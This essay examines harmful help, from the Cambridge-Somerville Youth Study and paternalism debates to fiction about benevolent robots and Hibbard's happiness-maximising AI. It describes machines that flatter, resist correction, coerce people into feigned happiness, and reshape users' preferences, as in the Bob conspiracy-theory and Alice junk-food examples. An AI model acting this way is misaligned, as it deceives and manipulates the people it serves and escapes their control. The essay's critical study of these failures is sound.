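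*Unwanted help* is meant to benefit someone who has not asked for it and does not want it. People often complain about it, which gives the helper a reason to stop. Help that people enjoy can do harm for much longer before anyone notices. The best-documented example of such harm is a programme for boys near Boston that began in the 1930s.

### The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study

Richard Clarke Cabot, a physician who taught social ethics at Harvard, thought that reformatories did little for young offenders and wanted to reach boys before they got into trouble. He proposed giving each boy a dependable adult friend from outside the family. Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2022) describe in *Cohort Profile* how he set out to test this. Schools, churches, welfare agencies and the police referred 1,953 boys from Cambridge and Somerville, in Massachusetts. Psychologists rated the eligible boys on 142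 characteristics, such as health, aggressiveness and trouble at home, and sorted 650 of them into matched pairs. A coin toss decided which boy in each pair would get a counsellor, while the other would get nothing. Gottfredson (2010) adds in *Deviancy training* that the staff assigned most of the pairs in batches and placed a few boys without any random choice.

The programme ran from June 1939 to the end of 1945. On average, counsellors visited each boy twice a month for five and a half years. They took the boys on trips, tutored them, sent some to doctors and advised their parents. Almost half the boys went to summer camp. Wartime shortages forced the staff to cut the number of pairs from 325 to 253 in 1942, and most of the later results concern the 506 boys who remained.

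Researchers checked court records in 1948 and 1956 and found no significant effect on crime. Joan McCord, a criminologist who had worked on the second check, believed the benefits would appear with better data. In the 1970s her team looked for the men, by then in their forties, and traced 98% of them. According to Freakonomics Radio's *When Helping Hurts*, one man's family said he had died in a car accident in Canada, but a research assistant found him alive in Cambridge and learned that his family had disowned him when he went to prison.

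In *A thirty-year follow-up of treatment effects*, McCord (1978) reported that two-thirds of the men said the programme had helped them, for example by keeping them out of trouble. Some said they would have gone to prison without their counsellors. The comparison with the other boys did not support this view. The first four rows of the table come from this follow-up, and the last comes from McCord (1981), *Consideration of Some Effects of a Counseling Program*.

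| Outcome by middle age | Had a counsellor | Had none |
|---|---|---|
| At least two crimes, among men with a criminal record | 78% | 67% |
| White-collar or professional job, by the men's own account | 29% | 43% |
| Treatment for alcoholism, according to official records | 7% | 8% |
| Death | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Any of: conviction for a serious crime, death before 35, or a diagnosis of alcoholism, schizophrenia or manic depression | 42% | 32% |

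Equal numbers from each group had a conviction, and the groups were about equally satisfied with life. But among the men who had died, those who had been treated died about six years earlier on average, and almost every difference favoured the men who had received no help. If counselling caused the gap in the last row, the programme produced about one extra bad outcome for every ten boys it took on. McCord found the results so surprising that she redid the whole analysis.

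The men could easily have missed an effect like this because none of them knew how his life would have turned out without the programme. A man who stayed out of prison could credit his counsellor, and one who went to prison could suppose that he would otherwise have gone sooner. McCord could estimate the effect on the group by comparing them with the matched boys.

The two-thirds figure may also overstate how many of the men were grateful. Only 113 treated men had returned the questionnaire, so two-thirds is about 75 of the original 253 men, and those whose lives had gone badly may have been less likely to reply. The grateful men may also have benefited while others were harmed, since comparing groups does not show which individuals the programme affected.

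Helpers' own impressions can be just as unreliable. Gottfredson evaluated a programme run in the schools of Charleston, South Carolina, in the early 1980s. Depending on the school, between 62% and 94% of teachers thought it had improved discipline. But among 1,161 struggling pupils, those randomly chosen for individual counselling and tutoring reported more involvement with drugs than those who were not. The chosen pupils also did better at school, and 76% of those in their final year graduated, compared with 42% in the other group. The teachers were judging the whole programme, and other parts of it seem to have reduced delinquency, so they were not simply mistaken. But they had no good way to see that the individual help was improving school results while possibly increasing involvement with drugs.

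McCord (2003), in *Cures That Harm*, concluded that evaluations that rely on clients' appreciation fail to detect harm. She also thought that researchers and journal editors were reluctant to publish unfavourable results from well-meaning programmes. If so, published studies make these programmes look more effective than they are.

### Why the programme might have done harm

McCord first suggested four explanations. Contact with adults who held different values might have caused inner conflicts that later affected the boys' health. The boys might have come to depend on help and resented losing it. The programme might have raised hopes that their lives could not meet, or taught them to see themselves as people who need help. She tested these ideas against the questionnaires and found some support only for the raised hopes, as the treated men were more likely to be dissatisfied with their jobs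 and marriages.

McCord later came to suspect the summer camps. In *When interventions harm* (1999), she, Thomas Dishion and François Poulin argued that teenagers teach each other to misbehave, a process the three called deviancy training. For example, one boy boasts about breaking into a house, and the others reward him by grinning and laughing. Boys who went to camp once did no worse than their matched partners, but boys who went more than once were more likely than their partners to turn out badly, by a ratio of ten to one. If this explanation is right, boys caused some of the harm by rewarding each other's boasts with smiles.

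In *Iatrogenic Effects of Group Treatment for Antisocial Youth*, Weiss, Caron and colleagues doubt that the summer camps harmed the boys who attended. Counsellors chose which boys to send, and may have picked those who were already in difficulty. The camps were not full of high-risk boys, and it is hard to see how a summer with other boys would cause schizophrenia, one of the bad outcomes. Weiss and colleagues also question the finding that boys who got the most attention did worst, since counsellors may have given more attention to boys who were not improving.

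This is a serious objection, because chance decided who got a counsellor but not who went to camp. Welsh (2025), in *The Longitudinal-Experimental Design and the Development and Prevention of Criminal Offending*, still thinks the evidence supports the influence of other boys. If the camps did the damage, Cabot's idea of an adult friend may have been harmless, and the staff could have prevented the harm by changing how the boys spent their summers.

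### How well the finding has held up

The evidence of harm is weaker than the table suggests. The difference in repeat offending appears only among men with a criminal record. Random assignment makes the two full groups comparable, but not the convicted men within them, because the programme may have influenced who was convicted.

The untreated boys also started with small advantages on 19 of 20 characteristics, according to Gottfredson's reanalysis of the original data. *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2019) reports that 15.2% of the untreated boys had fathers in professional or white-collar jobs, compared with 9.8% of the treated boys. This may explain part of the later gap between the two groups' own jobs.

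The same paper reports deaths up to 2017, 72 years after the programme ended, by which time 446 of the men had died. The median age at death was 69 for the treated men and 70 for the others. Eighteen treated men and 14 untreated men died before 40. Overall, the treated men's death rate was an estimated 18% higher, with a margin of error from 2% lower to 41% higher. Welsh and colleagues conclude that the early difference in deaths did not persist. The result is also compatible with a modest lasting harm, but not a large one.

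We can therefore be fairly confident that the programme failed to do what Cabot hoped, and less confident that it hurt anyone. Even if it had no effect, gratitude would look like a poor measure, since most of the men who answered believed that it had helped them. Their sincere thanks may still show that they had valued the company, and five years of enjoyable outings with a kind adult are worth something to a boy whatever happens to him later.

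### Support that works best when nobody notices

The counsellors' help was obvious, and research on couples suggests that this can be a disadvantage. *Invisible Support and Adjustment to Stress* (Niall Bolger, Adam Zuckerman and Ronald Kessler, 2000) studied couples in which one partner was preparing for the New York bar examination. Every day for about a month, the examinees recorded their mood and whether their partner had supported them, and the partners separately recorded whether they had given support. The examinees tended to feel more depressed after days when they noticed support. They did best when their partner reported giving support but they did not report receiving any.

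A partner might do this by quietly washing up, or by steering the conversation away from the exam. The diaries alone cannot prove that noticing support does harm, because people attract more obvious support when they are visibly struggling. Bolger and David Amarel therefore ran experiments, reported in *Effects of Social Support Visibility on Adjustment to Stress* (2007). Students who expected to give a speech met another student who was secretly working for the researchers. Her direct advice did not calm them and sometimes made them more distressed, but they felt better when she brought up the same sort of advice indirectly, as though she needed it herself. Open help seems to have implied that they were not coping.

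Other research complicates the advice to keep help hidden. *Receiving Support as a Mixed Blessing* (Marci Gleason and colleagues, 2008) found that people felt worse but closer to their partner on days when they received support. *The Paradox of Received Social Support* (Natalya Maisel and Shelly Gable, 2009) found that visible support was beneficial when it made people feel understood and cared for, while invisible support was no use when it did not fit the person's needs. The effect of help seems to depend on whether it fits the person and whether it suggests that they are incapable.

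In *Receiving Instrumental Support at Work*, Judith Deelstra and colleagues (2003) had temporary office workers do tasks alongside a colleague who sometimes stepped in to help. The workers reacted badly to help they had not requested, unless they faced a problem they could not solve without it.

Invisible support is hard to measure by people's reactions, because nobody thanks a partner for support they never noticed. A helper who depends on thanks will learn to help in ways that people notice, and a machine rewarded for smiles would have the same incentive.

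### What a gift is worth to the person who gets it

Joel Waldfogel (1993), in *The Deadweight Loss of Christmas*, compared what givers spend on presents with what the presents are worth to the people who receive them. He asked students at Yale to estimate what their Christmas presents had cost and how much they would have paid for them, ignoring sentimental value. In his first survey, the average student thought that friends and family had spent $438 and would have paid $313 for the same things, or about 71 cents for each dollar spent. From this and a second survey, Waldfogel estimated that between a tenth and a third of the money was wasted.

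People normally buy something for themselves only if they value it at least as much as its price, but someone buying a gift has to guess what the recipient would value. Waldfogel found that friends guessed well, while aunts, uncles and grandparents did worse and were also more likely to give cash. We would expect this if recipients value gifts at less than their price because the givers don't know them well.

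Sara Solnick and David Hemenway (1996) replied that he had left out the sentiment that makes a present worth giving. When they asked people for the total value of their gifts, including sentiment, the average was more than twice the cost. In another reply, John List and Jason Shogren (1998) held an auction in which students could actually sell their presents, which gave them a reason to answer honestly. These students also valued their presents at more than the price.

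These replies show that Christmas is not a waste of money on the whole. They are weaker evidence that givers choose well, since a grandmother's unwanted jumper may be precious only because she knitted it. Sentimental value also depends on the relationship, so a jumper from a government department would be valuable only if the recipient wanted to wear it.

In *Give Them What They Want* (2011), Francesca Gino and Francis Flynn found that recipients appreciated presents they had asked for more than ones they had not. Givers expected otherwise, apparently because they thought an unrequested present would seem more thoughtful. Recipients rarely correct this mistake, since most people say they love a present even when they don't, and a giver who relies on polite thanks can repeat it for decades.

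### Advice that worked for someone else

A helper who knows from experience that something works can be harder to discourage than one who is only guessing. In *Beware of Other-Optimizing* (2009), Yudkowsky described how this happens with advice on productivity. Someone reads nineteen web pages about methods that do nothing for them, then discovers a twentieth method that works wonderfully. It works because it suits them, but they conclude that it is the true method and start pressing it on other people. Their advice is no better than a page chosen at random from the twenty.

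LessWrong's *Other-optimizing* attributes the mistake to underestimating how much other people differ from oneself. Both the helper and the person being helped may be unaware of the differences that matter. If getting up at five transformed my working life, I may not know whether this was because of my sleep pattern, my job or having no children, so I cannot tell you which of these you would need to share for it to work for you.

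Polite answers make the error worse. Suppose the twentieth method works for one person in 20, and its discoverer recommends it to 20 friends, one of whom benefits. If ten others say it helped because they don't want to hurt the discoverer's feelings, the method appears to have worked for 11 out of 20. Yudkowsky thought such advice was especially dangerous from someone with power over the person receiving it. When the method fails, a boss or a parent can decide that the person isn't trying hard enough and insist that they keep using it.

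The argument applies best where people vary a great deal and nobody has run a proper trial. It would be a bad reason to stop recommending seat belts, but it may well apply to Cabot's counsellors. According to Freakonomics Radio, McCord suspected that the fairly privileged counsellors had unintentionally passed on values and expectations suited to their own opportunities to boys who would never have those opportunities. Ambitions that had served the counsellors well may have left a boy from a poor part of Somerville disappointed with the life he could get.

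### The argument over paternalism

People could refuse most of the helpers described so far. *Paternalism* means interfering with a person or overriding their choice for their own good. Its best-known opponent is John Stuart Mill, who argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others. He wrote that a person's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant." Mill objected to compelling people who are making a mistake, but not to arguing or pleading with them.

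One of Mill's reasons is that people care more about their own lives than strangers do, and know far more about their own feelings and circumstances. Outsiders have to rely on general assumptions that may be wrong or may not fit the case, so when they interfere, they will probably do it in the wrong way and in the wrong place. Waldfogel's aunts and uncles are a small example of this. Mill also thought that people develop their abilities by choosing for themselves. When others arrange someone's life, that person loses the chance to do this, even if the arrangement is comfortable.

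In the Cambridge-Somerville study, the counsellors were probably wrong about what would help, as Mill would have predicted of outsiders. But many of the men who had taken part as boys seem to have been wrong about it too, even thirty years later and with full knowledge of their own lives. This does not refute Mill's argument, which requires only that people judge their own good better than others would. He also excluded children from his principle, and the boys were between 5 and 13 when the programme began.

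His opponents point out that people sometimes endorse help they once resisted. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism* (1972), compared a parent's restrictions to a wager that the child will later see them as wise. He thought rational adults would also agree in advance to some limited interference, as insurance against their own weakness. For example, someone who gambles when drunk might ask a friend to keep their bank card for the evening. If they then demand it back, the friend can refuse while still respecting their earlier choice.

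Some people who are given help they did not want later approve of it. Stefan Priebe and colleagues (2009), in *Patients' Views and Readmissions 1 Year After Involuntary Hospitalisation*, interviewed psychiatric patients in England a year after doctors had admitted them against their will. About 40% thought that the admission had been justified. That is a substantial share, but most did not agree, so a doctor who is sure that a patient will be grateful later would often be wrong.

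Later endorsement can mislead as well. The Cambridge-Somerville men endorsed a programme that probably did them no good, because they could not see how their lives would have gone without it. An intervention may also change the standards a person judges it by, as when a strict upbringing produces an adult who approves of strict upbringings. A helper with enough power over someone's mind could guarantee approval in advance. Bostrom's electrodes, for example, would presumably leave people delighted to have them. Endorsement is better evidence when people know what they gave up and the helper has not shaped their judgement.

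A different objection is that some choices are too poorly informed to deserve Mill's protection. Mill agreed in one case, where someone is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn them. We may pull them back, because they do not want to fall into the river. The philosopher Joel Feinberg developed this into soft paternalism, which permits interference only when a choice is not truly voluntary, for example because the person is confused or missing a vital fact. On this view, we must let someone cross the bridge once they understand the danger.

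In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed helping people choose better without removing any options. One of their favourite examples is a pension scheme that employees join automatically unless they opt out. In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea found that automatic enrolment at one American company raised membership among fairly new employees from about half to 86%. However, many of them kept the company's default of a low contribution rate and a cautious fund, although nobody had told them that these suited their needs. Inertia seems to explain much of this, so a company could not treat the high membership rate as proof that its employees approved of the scheme.

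Sarah Conly goes further in *Against Autonomy* (2013), arguing that people reason so badly about some risks that the state should remove certain options, such as cigarettes. Her case is strongest where the harm is large, most people who suffer it wish they had chosen differently, and the facts about it vary little from person to person. Lung cancer meets these conditions much better than an unambitious career does. Mill's point about knowledge has most force when the right answer depends on what a particular person wants from life, which outsiders are worst placed to judge.

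### How far the helper resembles the smile-seeker

A helper who counts thanks and a machine that counts smiles both rely on something people can give without having benefited. Both can improve their score by making their help more conspicuous, or by helping people who are easily pleased. Freakonomics Radio interviewed Greg Boyle, a priest who runs a large programme for former gang members in Los Angeles. When asked how he knew it worked, he said no gang member would come if it didn't. He may be right that it works, but attendance doesn't prove it, because people also return to things that don't benefit them, such as slot machines.

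The comparison fails for helpers who ignore how people react. A father who forces his daughter to study law may love her and still ignore years of her misery, because he is certain that she will thank him. A smile-seeker would have let her drop the subject at the first frown. That would make it easier to live with than the father, or than the robots in Jack Williamson's fiction that protect people from every danger whether they like it or not. But training a machine to respect people's reactions could correct the father's fault and still leave the machine caring only about people's expressions, as the smile-seeker does.

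Helpers who care about the person, even if their motives are mixed, can also respond to evidence other than the person's reactions. McCord's son, Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, volunteered as a mentor to a boy of about 10 or 12 while he was at college, and loved it. When his mother told him her results, he decided that he could not justify continuing, and told the boy that he had too much work. He stopped because he thought the mentoring might be bad for the boy, though on current evidence he may have been too pessimistic. The same results would give a smile-seeker no reason to stop, since the boys in the programme had liked their counsellors.

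## Science-fiction stories about machines that make people happy

"With Folded Hands", a long story by the American writer Jack Williamson in the July 1947 issue of *Astounding Science Fiction*, is about robots that cannot stop helping people. Moskowitz (1966) reprinted it in the anthology *Doorway Into Time*, together with Isaac Asimov's "Liar!" (1941), about a robot that spares people's feelings. In a 2017 episode of the television series *Doctor Who*, robots kill anyone who is unhappy. In all three stories, the robots' purpose sounds reasonable but leads to a bad end, for a different reason each time.

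### The free trial

Underhill, the hero of "With Folded Hands", sells clumsy household androids in a small town. A rival firm, the Humanoid Institute, opens a branch there staffed only by small, graceful black robots. One great computer on a distant planet controls them all. Their rule, the Prime Directive, is "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm".

The humanoids begin by offering every household a free trial of a robot. Underhill's wife, Aurora, accepts while he is at work. By evening the robot has cleaned the house, given their daughter a music lesson and cooked the most elaborate dinner he can remember. To get the full service, people must sign over their property to the Institute.

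Underhill refuses to sign, but it makes little difference. Nobody will buy an android when a better robot is free, so his bank stops lending to him. The bank, now staffed by humanoids, then bankrupts him. When he orders the robot out of his house, it tells him it cannot leave unless Aurora asks. When she later wants to be rid of it, it says its function is to serve everyone forever.

The humanoids then remove one risk after another:

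| What they forbid or take away | Reason |
|---|---|
| Driving | It endangers human life |
| Wooden building blocks | They are hard and can splinter |
| Sweets | Being even slightly overweight shortens life |
| Windows that people can open | Someone might fall or jump out |
| Novels | They describe unhappy people in dangerous situations |
| Scientific research | Laboratories can produce new dangers |

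Most of these reasons are true but incomplete. Sweets do make people fat, and people do fall out of windows. But the humanoids give no weight to the pleasure of eating sweets or opening one's own window, so to them even a tiny risk justifies a ban. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem describes the same pattern, in which a machine gives up whatever its goal omits for small gains in what the goal includes.

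The theorem does not cover everything the family loses. The daughter, Gay, had hoped to become a great musician. The humanoids let her play the violin and teach her very well, but she gives it up because she knows she will never play as well as they do. A more lenient safety rule would not have prevented this.

### The man who wrote the rule

Aurora has taken in a sick old lodger called Sledge, who turns out to have invented the humanoids. Years earlier, one of his scientific discoveries had led to a war that ruined his planet. He wanted to build machines that nobody could use for war or crime, so he designed the central computer to protect the Prime Directive from all human interference.

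Sledge assumed that nearly everyone would be grateful, until a man crossed mountains and burning lava to kill him. The humanoids then told him that many people had needed brain surgery, drugs or hypnosis to be happy. On a tour of the planet, he found people who had nothing to do and could not kill themselves, because the humanoids counted suicide as a harm and kept anything lethal out of reach. When he tried to change the rule, the humanoids stopped him, because he had designed them to stop anyone who tried.

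The Prime Directive requires the humanoids to obey people as well as guard them, but guarding takes priority when the two conflict. In *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, Stoddard presents the story as an example of science-fiction writers commenting on one another's earlier work. The story's most likely target is Asimov's robots, whose First Law also forbids them to let a person come to harm "through inaction". Taken strictly, this law obliges a robot to prevent every harm it can, which is roughly what the humanoids do.

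Sledge had made an exception for himself, so the humanoids may not touch him, help him or get in his way unless he asks. His is the only refusal in the story that they respect, and they stop respecting it when he threatens the Prime Directive. With Underhill's help, he secretly builds a weapon to destroy the central computer from more than a hundred light-years away. The weapon fails, and it turns out that the humanoids have known about it all along. They let him finish it because they could use the technology to generate power.

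Sledge collapses, and the robot beside him does nothing, because the danger to the Prime Directive has passed and his exemption applies again. Struggling for breath, he gives up the exemption and accepts the full service. The humanoids treat this as consent, though he is desperately ill and believes he has lost everything.

### Two men who say they are happy

The next day Underhill finds Sledge in hospital, cheerful, with a bandaged head. A humanoid says they have removed a tumour that made Sledge believe he was their inventor and dislike the Prime Directive. Underhill realises that the humanoids have cut out Sledge's memories. Sledge remarks that the humanoids are "pretty wonderful", whoever designed them.

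The robot driving Underhill home notices that he is shaking and asks what is wrong. Underhill gasps that he is "perfectly happy, under the Prime Directive", and adds, "You won't have to operate on me." Williamson ends the story with Underhill's hands folded on his knees, and does not tell us whether the robot believes him.

Sledge is telling the truth, since the surgery has made him happy. A hedonist who accepts Bostrom's electrodes will find it hard to object to Sledge's condition. A desire theorist can object that Sledge had lived for fifty years by his desire to stop the humanoids, and that they removed this desire without satisfying it.

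Underhill is lying because he is terrified. Once unhappy people face surgery, they have at least as much reason as happy people to say they are happy, so saying it is no longer evidence of happiness. His situation resembles the bottom row of the earlier table about smiles, in which people smile equally often whether they are happy or not. The humanoids can see him trembling, so they do not have to rely on his words. But people who can control their trembling will do so, and the humanoids will find it harder and harder to tell whether their service makes anyone happy.

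A threat much milder than surgery could have a similar effect. If a hospital kept patients in longer whenever they reported feeling low, even out of real concern, some would learn to say they felt fine.

### Euphoride

Williamson expanded the story into a novel, *The Humanoids*, in 1949. According to a review by Monsen (2007), the novel's humanoids give people who remain unhappy a drug called euphoride, which reduces them to the mental state of children.

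Yudkowsky used the same word in his May 2003 objection to Hibbard, writing that Hibbard's goal "gets satisfied by euphoride". Yudkowsky did not mention Williamson, but the word is so unusual that he very probably had the novel in mind.

The drug serves a different purpose in each case. The humanoids use it to treat people whom their protection has made miserable, so they would not need it if everyone enjoyed being safe. Hibbard's machine, as Yudkowsky imagined it, would use the drug because it produces expressions of happiness, so it would have a reason to drug contented people too if that made them smile more.

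In the novel, rebels try to reprogram the humanoids so that they "cannot serve or defend any man except at his own command" and cannot restrain anyone against his will. This would let Aurora keep her sweets, but as worded it would also prevent the humanoids from restraining a murderer. It would also give little protection to people who had already taken euphoride, since they might ask for more.

Monsen finds the ending depressing and ambiguous, but the Kirkus review of a later edition of *The Humanoids* describes the novel as more hopeful than the original story.

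### A robot that reads minds

In Asimov's "Liar!", a robot called Herbie can read minds. Like Asimov's other robots, it must not harm people. Because it can see what people hope for, it counts disappointment and wounded pride as harm, so it tells people whatever they want to hear.

Susan Calvin, the company's robot psychologist, is secretly in love with a younger colleague, and Herbie tells her that the colleague loves her too. Peter Bogert, a mathematician, wants to be director. Herbie tells him that the director, Alfred Lanning, has already resigned and that Bogert will replace him. Bogert and Lanning disagree about some mathematics, and each believes he is right after talking to Herbie.

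Everyone is pleased for a while, but Calvin and Bogert end up worse off than if Herbie had said nothing. Calvin starts wearing make-up and seems happier. Then her colleague tells her that he is about to marry someone else, and when she goes to Herbie in shock, it tries to persuade her that she is dreaming. Bogert, believing that he will soon be in charge, insults Lanning, who suspends him.

Herbie has much better information than Hibbard's machine would have had, since it reads feelings directly and a polite smile could not fool it. Its mistake is to consider only how a person will feel on hearing an answer. OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o had a similar flaw, because users mostly rated answers before they could see the results of following them. The story suggests that measuring feelings more accurately would not fix this if developers still measured them as soon as people heard the answer. Asimov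 doesn't explain why such a clever robot fails to foresee that Calvin will discover the truth.

People also find it hard to refuse Herbie's help. Calvin says she does not want to know what her colleague thinks, and Herbie answers that it thinks she does. When Bogert and Lanning ask it to explain how it came to read minds, it refuses, because it can see that learning the answer from a machine would humiliate them. Herbie may be right about their feelings both times. But people cannot refuse a machine's help by saying no if it always trusts its own reading of their deeper wishes over what they say.

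Herbie's lies are discovered because the people it lies to work in the same building. When Bogert and Lanning go to it together and ask whether Lanning has resigned, any answer would hurt one of them, so it says nothing. Calvin then works out what it has been doing. She insists that it will hurt the two men whether or not it explains its mind-reading, and repeats this until it breaks down. A chatbot that flattered millions of people in private conversations would rarely have to talk to two of them at once.

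### Robots that kill the unhappy

Doctor Who's *Smile*, written by Frank Cottrell-Boyce, aired on 22 April 2017. The Doctor, a time traveller, takes his companion Bill to a beautiful, empty city on another planet. The city's walls are made of swarms of tiny robots called the Vardy. Foss (2017) explains in *Doctor Who writer inspired by professor's swarm robotics research* that Cottrell-Boyce named them after Andrew Vardy, who studies robot swarms at a Canadian university. Larger robots with emoji for faces communicate for the swarm. They give each visitor a badge that displays the wearer's mood on their back, where only other people can see it.

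According to Tardis Wiki's *Smile (TV story)*, the people who came to prepare the city had programmed the Vardy to keep everyone happy. This worked until an old woman died of natural causes and the people who knew her grieved. The Vardy had no concept of grief, so they treated it as a threat to happiness and killed anyone who felt it. Each killing caused more grief and more killings, until everyone in the advance party was dead.

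A machine can raise average happiness by killing unhappy people, as Hibbard recognised, but only if the survivors don't mind, and in the episode they do. If each death left two more people who could not hide their grief, one natural death would lead to 2,046 killings in ten rounds. The Vardy's killings create more unhappiness than they remove, and they end only when nobody is left to grieve.

People in the episode learn to fake happiness, as Underhill does. In the opening scene, one colonist smiles painfully while telling another that their mother is dead, because she knows what the robots do to anyone who looks sad. The Doctor and Bill later get past the robots by smiling, but when a robot grabs Bill, she is too frightened to keep smiling. People therefore find it harder to protect themselves by smiling when they are in more danger.

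Even if the Vardy could read grief perfectly, they would be wrong to treat it as a fault. Someone whose mother has just died usually does not want to feel cheerful about it, and a friend would not try to make them. On a desire theory, removing the grief could make that person's life worse. A hedonist would have to count the grief as bad, but could still value the love that causes it, since that love gives people much pleasure at other times.

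The Doctor stops the killing by wiping the robots' memories, so they no longer know they belong to the colonists. This ends their job of making people happy without giving them a better idea of happiness, and the colonists now have to negotiate with them for permission to live in the city. The Doctor compares what happened to a tale about a magic haddock that grants wishes. A fisherman wishes for his son to come home from a war and for a hundred gold pieces. His son's body comes home, with a hundred gold pieces for his service. This is a perverse instantiation in Bostrom's sense, because the fish grants exactly what the man asked for.

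### Pursuing a sign or guarding a single good

The Vardy respond to a sign of happiness, so a forced smile satisfies them, and they kill people who show honest grief. The humanoids, by contrast, pursue safety, which is actually good for people, and they provide it well. Aurora will probably live longer without the car and the sweets. The humanoids' mistake is to let safety outweigh everything else and to allow no one to decline it. Measuring risk more accurately would not help, because it might only reveal more things to ban.

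One earlier test for telling a smile-seeker from a well-wisher was whether a machine still helps when the only useful help will make a person frown. The humanoids would pass, because they take away Aurora's sweets even though this makes her cry. The test can therefore rule out a machine that only seeks smiles, but it cannot show that a machine is safe to live with.

Herbie, in "Liar!", resembles the humanoids more than a flatterer, because it lies to spare people pain and not to win their approval. Sparing people a hurtful answer does benefit them, but Herbie lets this outweigh their need to know the truth. Herbie and the humanoids follow similar rules against harm, but both interpret "harm" broadly, with Herbie including hurt feelings and the humanoids including every physical risk.

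Machines that protect a single good can also end up pursuing a sign of happiness. The humanoids' protection makes people miserable, and when the humanoids set out to remove that misery, people have a reason to pretend to be happy.

### What a story can support

In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), Yudkowsky complained that people who discuss AI often start from *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*, as if these films were historical cases. He argued that writers choose events to make a good story, so their stories are not forecasts. He quoted Bostrom's question of when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct with nothing to replace it. Such a future may be possible, but it would make a poor story because the hero would have nothing to do.

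Yudkowsky also pointed out that adding detail makes a story more convincing but less likely to come true. For "With Folded Hands" to come true, the humanoids would have to spread by giving their service away, take over the economy, ban small risks, resist every change to their rule and operate on people who object. If each of these five steps had a 70% chance of following from the ones before, the chance of all five happening would be only about 17%. Readers who have followed Underhill through all five may well think the sequence is more likely than that.

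Amor Mundi's *From Future Shock to Future Fatigue* (2008), a post on a blog critical of Yudkowsky and other futurists, quotes a reader's complaint that they had begun to dismiss all science fiction as an irrational way to think about the future. The complaint has some merit. A story can draw attention to a possibility that nobody had considered, and Williamson noticed in 1947 that a machine devoted to people's happiness might frighten them into claiming to be happy. A coherent story can also refute a claim that something is impossible. Williamson's humanoids are a good counterexample to the claim that a machine told to guard people from harm could never harm them. Nozick's experience machine works in the same way.

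Stories provide almost no evidence of how often such failures would happen. Magazines rarely publish stories about robots that work without incident, so the number of fictional disasters reflects what readers enjoy. For the same reason, a danger is not less likely because it has appeared in a film, and people who dismiss a risk as "science fiction" are also treating fiction as evidence.

Readers can also draw different lessons from "With Folded Hands". Monsen connects the humanoids with seat-belt laws and dietary laws, and the Libertarian Futurist Society gave the story its award for classic fiction in 2018. Williamson, however, said in an interview quoted in Galaxy Press' *The Story Behind Jack Williamson's With Folded Hands* that he wrote it just after the Second World War, when the atomic bomb had made people fear that well-intended inventions might have disastrous results. He traced its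 emotional force to his childhood on an isolated frontier, where adults tried to protect him from every hazard. In a comment on the same page, a retired army officer recalls telling Williamson that the story was about tyranny with good intentions. By the officer's account, Williamson seemed shocked and said that it was about the misuse of technology.

An argument depends on fictional evidence if removing the story would weaken the argument. Yudkowsky's 2003 objection to Hibbard does not depend on fictional evidence, because it would be just as strong if Williamson had never written about euphoride.

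## Attempts at repair: better measures, restraint and asking first

Hibbard revised his design for a machine that values human happiness in 2004, 2008 and 2012. The first two revisions changed what the machine measures, and the last changed whose judgement counts. Other researchers accept that the measure will be imperfect. Some limit how hard a machine pursues it, and others want the machine to check with people before it acts.

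### From expressions to life satisfaction

In *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* (2004), Hibbard replaced the machine's fixed ability to recognise happiness with one that kept learning from people's agreement. He also wanted the machine to weight long-term happiness heavily, so that it would not pander to people now and leave them miserable later.

In another change, Hibbard proposed that the dead should continue to count, at the lowest possible score, so that the machine would have no reason to kill unhappy people to raise average happiness. Suppose two people score 8 and 2 out of 10, an average of 5. If the second person dies and is no longer counted, the average rises to 8, but if that person still counts as zero, it falls to 4. However, this also gives the machine a reason to prolong every life, including that of a dying patient in agony who wants treatment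 to stop.

Yudkowsky thought that agreement was as easy to fake as a smile. In a 2006 email, he replaced the molecular smiley-faces with molecular speakers playing "Yes! Good job!" Hibbard answered that people overwhelmingly agree about what a human being is, so a machine that learned from their agreement would not mistake a speaker for a person. Hibbard may well have been right, but a machine can also get real people to agree by flattering or frightening them.

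*The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract* (Hibbard, 2008) replaced happiness with expressions of long-term life satisfaction, as opposed to short-term euphoria. Hibbard preferred this to a complicated formula for wellbeing because it leaves people free to judge their own lives. It is a much better target than smiles, because a drug that made people grin for a week but regret it for a year would score badly. Paralysing someone's face into a smile would also score badly, provided the person could still report how their life was going.

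### When a machine can change what satisfies people

In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (September 2012), Hibbard admitted that life satisfaction was also a seriously flawed measure, because a machine rewarded for it would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He still denied that his original machine would have filled the galaxy with smiley-faces, but he now considered that argument moot.

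People's satisfaction depends on their lives and on what they want from them. A machine can therefore raise satisfaction by improving people's lives or by lowering their standards, and lowering their standards may be much easier. People whose standards have been lowered really are satisfied and can truthfully report it, so a more accurate measure of satisfaction would not reveal a problem.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) modelled this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Reinforcement learning usually uses a single reward function to score everything the system does. In their model, the person has a different reward function, R_θ, for each "cognitive state" θ, which covers their preferences, beliefs and emotions at that moment. The system's actions can change θ, and so change how the person scores whatever comes next.

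In one of their examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob doesn't want to see them and would score the first exposure at −100. But it would turn him into a believer, and he would then score every further exposure at +100. If leaving him alone scores zero, showing him conspiracy theories for H steps earns a total of

−100 + 100 × (H − 1)

This is zero after two steps and positive from the third onwards, so a system that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur and plans at least three steps ahead will make him a conspiracy theorist.

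In a gentler example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant has learned that people are more satisfied when it soothes their worries about health than when it keeps nagging them, so it helps Alice eat badly without guilt. She is sincerely content, though this outcome would have horrified her when she made the original request.

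Researchers have little direct evidence of how much AI systems change what people want. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) point out that developers usually treat users' preferences as stable and independent of the AI, although they are neither, and that few people have studied the AI's influence on them empirically. In the four-week trial of friendly chatbots, the friendlier versions left people more interested in having an AI companion, which hints at such an influence.

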